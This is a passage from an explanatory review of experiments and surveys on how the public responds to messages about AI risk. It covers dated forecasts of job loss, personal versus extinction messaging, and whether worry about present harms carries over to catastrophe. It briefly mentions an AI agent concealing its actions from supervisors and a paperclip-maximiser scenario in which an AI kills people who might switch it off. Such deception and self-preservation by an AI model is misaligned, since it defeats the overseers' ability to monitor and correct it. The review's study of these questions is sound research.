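The experiment is good evidence that stating a nearer date in a text like this one does little, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people were convinced of a nearer date, because few participants seem to have been. The Texas hurricane experiment had the same problem.

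The failure also helps test the credibility explanation. If people had believed the 2060 forecast and dismissed the 2026 one, those who read "2060" should have moved their own estimates towards 2060, so people who had expected automation sooner would have given later dates. Neither the abstract nor the press release mentions such a shift, though the full results for each group could show one.

The experiment could also have missed small changes. Someone who expects AI to take over her job in 2050 might give an unfamiliar forecast one-tenth of the weight in her revised estimate. The 2026 forecast would then move her estimate to about the middle of 2047, and the 2060 forecast would move it to 2051. If everyone reacted like this and people's estimates had an SD of 20 years, the two groups' average estimates would differ by about 0.17 SD. If half of that difference carried over to worry, the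 groups would differ in worry by less than 0.09 SD, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

### Stubborn beliefs, a weak text or bad luck

Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". People may have formed a view of their own job over years of doing it, and a paragraph about expert opinion is unlikely to outweigh that experience.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives some support to this idea. The institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is as important as credit cards, 8 as electricity and 9 as agriculture. The public's average rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Nine months of news about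 AI had barely changed the public's expectations, so it would be surprising if one short text had changed them much.

But people do sometimes revise their views about automation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave randomly chosen people in the US and Germany scientific information about how new technology is likely to affect jobs. They became less concerned, and their reactions depended on what they had believed beforehand. As with the flood maps, the same information can alarm one person and reassure another. Menon and Zhang's participants may have differed in a similar way, which the averages would not show.

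The text may also have presented the date too weakly. Reading any version raised concern, but the date was a single detail in a passage about experts, technologies and professions, and some readers may not have noticed it. A timeline showing what would happen to the reader's profession year by year might make more of an impression.

Participants may also not have seen 2060 as far away. Someone who was 30 at the time of the experiment will be 66 in 2060, so all three forecasts fall within a normal working life. A 55-year-old will be 91 and have no job to lose. If a nearer date raises concern through self-interest, the date should matter much more to older workers than to younger ones, and averaging the two groups would make its effect look small.

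Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a few measurements to the same design.

| Explanation | What to measure or change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People did not believe 2026 | How credible the forecast seemed; who made it | A more trusted source makes the 2026 forecast raise worry |
| People kept their earlier beliefs | Expected date and confidence, some weeks before | Confident people barely move, even if they find the forecast plausible |
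| People overlooked the date | Whether they remember it afterwards | Many cannot recall it, and a more prominent date has a larger effect |
| The 2060 result was chance | The same questions in a new and larger sample | The extra worry disappears |

A question about credibility would be easy to add. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave people with experience in machine learning a short reading, then asked how far they agreed that its arguments and evidence were "plausible and convincing". With such a question, researchers can distinguish readers who rejected the text from those who accepted it but didn't change their minds.

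Asking about credibility is not quite enough, because people who already worry about AI may find an early date more believable for that reason. Researchers should also vary the source at random, for example by attributing the same forecast to a panel with a good record in one version and to an anonymous commentator in another. Ideally, they should ask about earlier beliefs in a separate survey, since people who have just named a year may feel obliged to stick to it.

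### Nobody seems to have varied the date of a catastrophe

The date may matter differently for the threat of losing a job to AI than for the threat of dying because of it. A worker who learns that her job will last two more years rather than 20 can save money or train for something else. Nobody can prepare for extinction in this way, so learning that it is near would be of less practical use. But the threat of dying within three years might frighten people in a way that unemployment doesn't.

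The policies in Menon and Zhang's experiment also differ from those that campaigners against AI catastrophe want. A basic income and retraining would help people after AI has taken their jobs, while the campaigners want to prevent the catastrophe. Limits on automation come closest to what they want, and a shorter timeline did not generally increase support for those limits either. But people may oppose limits on automation because they like cheaper goods, and still support strict rules for AI that could kill them.

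Menon and Zhang's appears to be the only experiment published in 2025 or 2026 that randomly varies the date of human-level AI, and it measured concern about jobs. None seems to have varied the date of superintelligence or human extinction, or measured how a date affects concern about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that texts about existential risk raise concern about catastrophe, but they compared kinds of message rather than dates. In *Anticipating AI*, Fossett et al. (2026) registered a randomised trial on how beliefs about AI progress affect people's decisions about learning. They are keeping its design secret until it ends so that participants don't find out what it tests. The trial might vary a timeline, though its subject is education rather than fear.

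An earlier study, Choi (2023), found that people saw more risk in AI, but no more benefit, when its effects were described as coming in the near rather than the more distant future. This is a reason not to treat Menon and Zhang's result as final. The two findings may also be compatible, since a person can judge a technology riskier without worrying more about losing a job to it.

### Short timelines have become familiar

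Menon and Zhang collected their data in March 2024, and forecasts that advanced AI will arrive within a few years have since become common. Gizmodo quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting in 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The combined forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2026 was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030.

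A campaigner who says "within three years" can now cite people who build the technology, which may make the claim easier to believe. Workers also seem to take short timelines more seriously than the 2024 experiment might suggest. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

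Other experts still give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and thought that if so, this would probably happen around 2050. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, a sceptical reader can easily find experts who disagree with a three-year forecast, and may suspect that company leaders promise rapid progress to attract investors.

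Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon have also become more familiar, and people learn less from a claim they have already heard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Estimates tended to rise less among people who already knew more about the subject (a correlation of −0.38).

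The event was not an experiment on timelines and had no control group, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical. Those who knew the subject may have started with higher estimates, which left less room for an increase. Still, if familiarity has a similar effect on the wider public, a three-year forecast may now be more believable than it was in 2024 but change fewer minds.

Hearing forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon has not made AI a leading political issue either. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026, cites January polling in which AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but was still outside Americans' top 20.

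When a forecast looks only a few years ahead, its date also passes soon. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and 2026, the earliest year Menon and Zhang used, is almost over. A teacher who was told in 2024 that AI could take her job by now, and still has it, may trust the next forecast less, even if AI has improved enormously. Testing this would require following the same people for several years, and Menon and Zhang surveyed their participants only once.

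## Do messages about personal stakes in AI work better than messages about extinction?

A nearer date did little to raise concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but campaigners can also make AI more personal by writing about the reader's own job or children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. When they asked Americans to compare short messages about AI, those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst, but they did not test whether the messages made people more worried or more likely to act. In other experiments, telling workers that their own jobs are at risk has had mixed effects on their policy views, and people have become more supportive of government action without becoming more afraid for themselves.

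### The argument for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues try to explain why three years of prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, did not produce a mass movement. They argue that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth. They also argue that an AI takeover feels distant because nobody has lived through one, whereas most workers can imagine losing a job and most parents can imagine losing a child.

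They therefore advise campaigners to begin with harms that people already recognise. Public pressure over jobs or chatbots could lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They accept that this pressure might instead lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

The psychological basis for this advice is weaker than it may appear. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. But people can remember a message without acting on it, and the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that the effect occurs with messages about AI.

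The threat of mass death did mobilise people against nuclear weapons, which seems to count against the argument. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success, but argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That may be right, but Hiroshima also proved that the weapons worked, so people may have acted mainly because they believed the danger was real, whether or not they could picture themselves in it.

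A lack of concern about catastrophe doesn't seem to be the problem either. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs.

### How the message test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach's team surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

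This technique is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose, which helps because many people give high marks to everything when they rate messages one at a time.

Suppose a question shows one message each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction. A respondent picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons:

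- jobs beats children, weapons and extinction;
- children and weapons both beat extinction.

Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown, and answers to other questions can help settle it.

With 15 questions of four messages each, a respondent sees 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 appears about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. With invented figures:

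- A jobs message chosen as most compelling 1,400 times and least compelling 500 times scores (1,400 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or about 0.26.
- An extinction message chosen as most compelling 600 times and least compelling 1,300 times scores (600 − 1,300) ÷ 3,500, or −0.20.

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. A message that scores zero was therefore average for this set, and may still have had an effect.

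In the real survey, messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

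### What the ranking leaves open

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test can't show this because it didn't include a group that saw no message. The table gives three invented cases in which the jobs message would probably still rank first. Its figures are each message's effect on the share of people who sign a petition, compared with no message.

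| | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | +6 points | +4 points |
| Only jobs works | +6 points | No change |
| Extinction backfires | +6 points | −4 points |

Knowing which of the two messages works better is enough for a campaigner who can send only one, but an organisation that already warns about extinction needs to know whether its warnings help, do nothing or do harm.

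The respondents were also predicting what would move them, and people often misjudge which messages lead to action, as they did with tree planting in the 63-country climate trial. People also often fail to act on their intentions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) gave people in three countries the chance to sign a real petition about AI. Almost 43% said they were willing to sign, but only about 3% did.

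With three messages per theme, the wording of a single message can also change a theme's score. One message about mental health, in which someone said that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The three extinction messages may also have been unusually weak. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than persuasive tactic, but they would need many more messages per theme to be confident of that.

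Even if jobs and children are the best themes, personal stakes may not be the reason. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans encounter, did better than messages about mental health and inequality, which many live with. People without children ranked the messages about children second. The over-65s, most of whom have presumably retired, were among those most engaged by messages about jobs. These results make more sense if people chose the themes because they care about workers and children in general.

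The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on AI. They had a strategy to recommend, and the test supported it. However, they don't seem hostile to warnings about extinction, since they write that such warnings moved them to act.

### Why people can fear for their jobs without making it political

Results from focus groups gave Trippenbach and colleagues a reason to doubt their own advice. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own employment as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

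Someone who fears losing her job to AI can start an evening class next week, whereas campaigning for a law takes longer, depends on thousands of other people and may not help her in time. A message about her job could therefore worry her but lead her only to retrain, not to campaign.

Many people also worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them, and very few worry more about themselves. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the research group ClearerThinking ran in October 2025. The researchers asked participants how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society before showing them any list of dangers.

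| | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Highly concerned about society | 55% |
| Highly concerned about their own life | 35% |
| More concerned about society than about themselves | 43% |
| Equally concerned about both | 54% |
| More concerned about themselves than about society | 2.4% |

Arntz and colleagues found a similar gap in the US and Germany. A majority saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

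The ClearerThinking participants then rated 16 possible problems with AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that job loss came fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Scams can happen to anyone, but misinformation and authoritarian control mainly threaten society as a whole. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. If worry came mostly from personal stakes, people would probably be more selective, with artists worrying about plagiarism and drivers about automation.

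This was a small online sample, and it doesn't show that personal messages fail. A personal message might have more room to raise concern, since so few people worry mainly about themselves. But concern about society is more common and may matter more for politics.

Political scientists call concern about effects on society "sociotropic", in contrast to self-interest. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) explains why a person whose own job is safe might still want the government to help those who lose theirs. People tend to support helping others who fall on hard times through no fault of their own. Widespread unemployment can also hurt those who keep their jobs. In very unequal regions, for example, fear of crime makes rich people more supportive of redistribution.

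Personal stakes can also involve more than money. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that people who get meaning, community and status from their work appear to react most strongly when they think technology will destroy jobs in their industry. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues, where people often talked about respect and being replaceable. A message that mentions only lost wages may miss what some workers fear.

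### What happens when workers learn that their own jobs are at risk

Several researchers have tested the effect of telling workers about the risk to their own jobs. In the three experiments in Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines*, some participants read about automation in general and others about the risk to their own job. Haslberger and colleagues report that this changed what people believed about the risk, but their policy views stayed the same, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary. Participants also did not become less hostile to immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), even though they had seen evidence that automation threatened far more jobs than either.

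Golin and Rauh got a different result in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. Telling a representative sample of US workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation changed how much tax and government support the workers wanted. The two results may both be right, because Zhang asked about other policies, including ones to prepare workers for new technology.

Campaigners against AI catastrophe care more about regulation than about compensation, and some of the evidence on regulation is more encouraging. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people threatened by technology prefer compensation or policies that slow the technology down. As Haslberger and colleagues summarise it, reading about the risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation.

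Battiston and colleagues describe an even more personal test, in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI doing the task each worker did most often at work. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

But *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports that people responded little, on average, to news about how technology would affect jobs. The researchers gave people news about either routine or white-collar work. They expected it to increase support for regulation, especially among people who read about their own type of job.

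Direct experience of AI can even make it seem less threatening. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The researchers then compared the answers of the ChatGPT group with those of the others:

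- **Worry about their own job:** no difference on average.
- **Views of AI:** the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.
- **Social policy:** they were more supportive of government training for anyone who wants new skills.

The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs. To explain why it didn't, they suggest that participants expected to benefit personally but saw that others might lose out. This explanation is still a guess, because they didn't register it in advance or measure concern for others directly. But the result shows that people can become more supportive of a policy without becoming more worried about themselves.

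The fall in perceived threat to humanity suggests that campaigners' attempts to make AI feel closer could backfire. The participants had just used AI briefly, on tasks where most found it useful. Longer use may have a different effect, at least on fears about work. Hartley and colleagues found that Americans who use generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who don't. The estimate was about three percentage points higher for each extra ten hours of weekly use. But workers chose how much to use AI, so this doesn't prove that using it made them afraid.

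### A message about everyone's jobs

Battiston and colleagues tested an impersonal message. In late 2024 they gave 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic version, the politician said that AI and automation would reduce the number of jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers, but said nothing specific about the reader's occupation.

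Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job, so personal worry can't easily explain the increase.

However, people who read the statement were no more willing to sign a petition than those who read nothing. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three percentage points.

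People over 65 were an exception. The pessimistic statement made them 7.7 points more willing to sign the pessimistic petition, but it made almost no difference to people under 35, who have most of their careers ahead of them. Although Battiston and colleagues looked at many groups, an effect this clear is unlikely to be due to chance. As in Trippenbach's test, a message about jobs seems to have worked especially well on people who are mostly retired.

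None of these experiments compared a message about jobs with one about extinction. They show that a warning about harm to society can increase support for government action without increasing personal fear, which weakens the argument that messages about AI must be personal. They don't show that a warning about extinction would have the same effect.

### Local harms and named victims

Campaigners can point to data centers as a local harm, and people are less supportive of having one nearby. In a July 2026 poll by the campaign group America Is All In (2026), supporters outnumbered opponents by nine points when the question was about data centers in general. When it was about the respondent's own community, opponents led 44% to 35%.

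This difference is large, but it may have little to do with how close AI feels. A data center next door, unlike one in another state, brings noise and possibly higher bills. In a poll reported by Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), concerns about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support for data centers.

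Making the harm easier to picture did not help in the one experiment that tried it. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, told 2,247 US voters how much water and electricity a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used in a month. Some also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, and others that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes. These comparisons had little effect on opposition to a local data center, which was above 60% in every group. With opposition that high, there may have been few people left to persuade.

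Local opposition may partly express a wider dislike of AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People judged the other facilities by their advantages and drawbacks, but they judged data centers partly by what they thought of the AI industry. Campaigners would need evidence of the reverse, that thinking about a local data center makes people more worried about AI catastrophe, and no experiment on data centers seems to have measured this.

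There is even less evidence about named victims. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Participants in their focus groups also mentioned him repeatedly. But it's impossible to tell from search figures whether people were responding to a named victim, to the fact that he was a child or just to the amount of news coverage.

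The closest experiment, Kirkpatrick's *Communicating Proximity*, compared two kinds of news story about AI's threat to people's livelihoods. Episodic stories focus on particular cases, while thematic stories describe the general trend. Construal level theory predicts that episodic stories should make the threat feel closer, but the thematic stories did so instead. Perhaps readers see an episodic story as one person's bad luck in a job unlike their own, while a story about the whole economy includes them. This was a single study of a harm far short of catastrophe, but it gives campaigners a reason to test stories about individual victims before building a campaign around them.

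### What nobody has tested for catastrophe itself

Messages about losing a job differ from messages about human extinction in the size and type of harm, as well as in how personal the harm is. To test the effect of distance alone, researchers would have to describe the same AI catastrophe in every version of the message and change only how near it seems. No published experiment appears to have done this for any of the four dimensions of distance.

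| Dimension | Closest evidence on AI | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Forecasts of job losses with dates of 2026, 2030 and 2060 | Loss of control in three years or in 40 |
| Space | Polls about data centers in general and in one's own community | The same disaster beginning in the reader's town or in another country |
| Social closeness | Videos of AI doing a worker's own main task | The same disaster described through the reader's family or through strangers |
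| Likelihood | Texts about existential risk, compared with other kinds of message | The same disaster with high or low stated odds |

Social closeness is the kind of closeness most relevant to the advice to make messages personal. In a suitable experiment, one group could read that a loss of control over AI would kill billions of people, a second could read that it would kill billions of people, including the reader's own children, and a third could read nothing about AI.

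## Does concern about present-day AI harms carry over to catastrophic risk?

Campaigners who begin with jobs or chatbots, as Trippenbach and colleagues advise, hope that people who worry about those harms will go on to worry about catastrophe, or at least support laws that help prevent it. No published experiment has shown that this happens. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the largest experiments on the subject, but they mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. They found little sign of this.

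### Three ways the two concerns could be related

Suppose a woman reads about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself. Her concern carries over to catastrophic risk if she concludes that AI companies release systems they can't control, and becomes more worried about what a far more capable system could do. The two concerns compete if she decides that chatbots are the real problem and that talk of extinction gets in the way of fixing them. If she sees no connection between them, her view of extinction stays the same.

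| Relationship | Concern about catastrophe after reading about present harms | Concern about present harms after reading about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Rises | Rises |
| Competition | Falls | Falls |
| Independence | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Concern may carry over more easily from catastrophic risk to present-day harms than the other way around. Someone who comes to believe that AI could end humanity has a reason to distrust it with hiring decisions too, but learning that AI makes biased hiring decisions tells them little about the risk of extinction. Researchers therefore have to test each direction separately.

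The form of the question also matters. If people rate each risk on its own scale, they can raise one rating without lowering the other. Competition between the two concerns is more likely to appear when people have to rank the risks or divide a fixed sum of money between them.

Surveys, including ClearerThinking's, suggest that concern about present-day AI harms is at least correlated with concern about catastrophic risk. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to judge 18 possible harms, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. Voters who thought a financial meltdown likely also tended to think catastrophic risks likely (correlations above 0.5), whereas experts mostly treated the two as separate.

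This pattern could mean that voters see economic harm as a step towards catastrophe. But it would also appear if some people distrust AI in general and rate every danger as high, in which case making them more worried about economic harm would not change their views on catastrophe.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Public argument has mostly been about whether the two concerns compete. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such talk distracts people from present harms, as critics fear.

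They ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Each experiment had four groups:

- one read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence;
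- one read five about harms that AI causes now, such as biased decisions and misinformation;
- one read five about AI's benefits;
- a control group read no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

Participants then judged existential risks, present risks and benefits. In the first experiment, a single question asked about both AI's "capability" to cause each one and how likely this was. Hoes and Gilardi realised that answers might reflect both likelihood and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The last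 column shows whether the result remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect (points on that scale) | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
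| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about one point, the effect was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, about three times the average effect of the climate messages that Rode and colleagues pooled. The effect was smaller on the ten-point scale, where 0.31 points is about 3% of the range.

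Six of the seven results for present harms are positive, whereas competition between the two concerns would make them negative. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of present harms about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of existential risks. Some concern may therefore have carried over from catastrophe to the present, though the evidence was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test.

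The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. After reading about human extinction, people may have found a biased hiring decision less significant. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, where the figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

Whatever they had read, people in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two roughly equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about present harms, but none of the three measures was a rating of how worried people felt. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, points out that people may only have been saying that extinction is less likely. That would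 be a sensible answer, since misinformation is already here.

### Do texts about present harms raise concern about catastrophe?

Hoes and Gilardi do not report whether reading about present harms changes people's concern about existential risks, which is the result that matters for a campaigner who wants to begin with chatbots. One of their groups read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. The article plots that group's average ratings in the third experiment but gives no estimate of how they differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could calculate the difference.

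A reader commenting on the blog post makes the same point, that a finding in one direction doesn't establish the reverse. The study gives a little indirect evidence. When Hoes and Gilardi checked which answers went together, existential risks and present harms formed two separate groups. High ratings for one existential risk tended to go with high ratings for the others, more than with high ratings for present harms. That makes complete carry-over unlikely, but the two groups could still be related.

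Even a null result from the published data would be hard to interpret. According to the blog post's reading of the plotted averages, existential headlines raised concern about present harms at least as much as headlines about present harms did. If so, the present-harm headlines mostly repeated what people already believed, and so would have created little new concern that could carry over, much as the hurricane paragraph in Texas failed to make climate change feel nearer.

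The experiments also can't show whether the two causes compete for money and politicians' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A government with time for only one AI bill must choose what to put in it, even if every voter cares about both problems.

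This competition may not have been severe. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once argued that talk of existential risk was a distraction, has said that he was wrong. He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the claim that talk of extinction draws investment into AI and so worsens present harms, on the grounds that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

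### The case for linking present harms to catastrophe

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that researchers were wrong to treat near-term and long-term problems as unconnected. They wrote that policies and collaborations developed for today's problems could greatly affect how the later ones turn out. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software would have staff and legal powers it could later use on more dangerous systems.

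A campaigner can also argue that the same failures are already happening on a small scale. Engineers often can't explain why a neural network recommends refusing a prisoner parole. For the same reason, they might be unable to tell what goals a much more capable system is pursuing. An AI agent that conceals its actions from its supervisors shows that systems can deceive people, and a few companies' control over today's best models shows how AI could concentrate power. On this argument, present harms are evidence about catastrophe even if they don't lead to it.

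Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that present harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe. She contrasts two routes:

- In a **decisive** catastrophe, an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. In the standard example, someone tells it to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills people because they might switch it off or because it can use their atoms.
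- In an **accumulative** catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock brings about a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. By then deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to know what is true, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals break into networks of household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

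If Kasirzadeh is right, deepfakes are part of how a catastrophe could happen, and a campaigner warning about them only needs to explain the connection. But her scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly around the world, but the world largely recovered, so it gives little reason to think that recovery from such a crisis would be impossible.

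*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more modest version of the causal argument, in which today's AI makes other threats to humanity worse. For instance, disinformation that turned people against vaccines could make an engineered pandemic deadlier. The paper gives no figures for the size of this effect and is presented as a first step.

These arguments are about whether the risks are connected, and they can be sound even if ordinary readers never make the connection. Which argument a campaigner can honestly use also depends on the catastrophe they fear. If they fear a gradual collapse, they can say that job losses and surveillance are part of the danger. If they fear a sudden loss of control, they have to argue instead that a present failure is evidence of how future systems will behave.

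### A narrow remedy, or a misled audience

People usually look for a remedy specific to the harm they see. If a chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, the obvious response is to keep children off chatbots or make the company add a filter. A legislature could do both within a year, and voters would feel that it had dealt with the problem, but the risk of losing control of a far more capable system would not have changed.

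The commenter on the blog post takes the objection further, arguing that people who think bias or job loss is "the real problem with AI" may design clever solutions to it, draw money and talented people away from work on preventing catastrophe, and then accept ever more powerful systems as long as those systems don't have that fault. The commenter argues that halting superintelligence development would also give people more time to deal with the smaller harms.

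The blog post itself argues that most measures against one kind of harm help with the other or leave it unchanged, although some short-term fixes would stop working on more capable systems. That seems true of only some measures. Independent testing before release could catch both a chatbot that harms children and a model that deceives its developers, but an age limit could address only the first. Kasirzadeh also proposes different measures for each kind of risk, with international controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risks and a network of sector regulators for accumulative ones.

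Campaigners could therefore focus on present harms that independent testing would help prevent. That choice would matter more than whether people's concern carried over to catastrophic risk, because people can support a law for one reason and get its other benefits too.

Using present-day harms to raise concern about catastrophe could also make people less trusting. Someone who joins a campaign to protect children online may feel used if she later learns that its organisers mainly want to stop the development of superintelligence. Arguments that skip steps could also reduce trust. Job losses don't by themselves show that machines will one day disobey people, and a reader who notices the gap may doubt the rest of the message. None of the experiments described here measured whether people felt misled.

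Adding catastrophe to a list of present harms may also give opponents an easy target. According to the blog post, critics faced with several arguments often attack the one they find weakest and ignore the others. If they attack the argument about extinction, they could discredit the complaint about chatbots as well.

### Starting with current problems in focus groups

The closest thing to a test of the campaigners' approach is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the communications firm Engagious. It describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in late July and mid-August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

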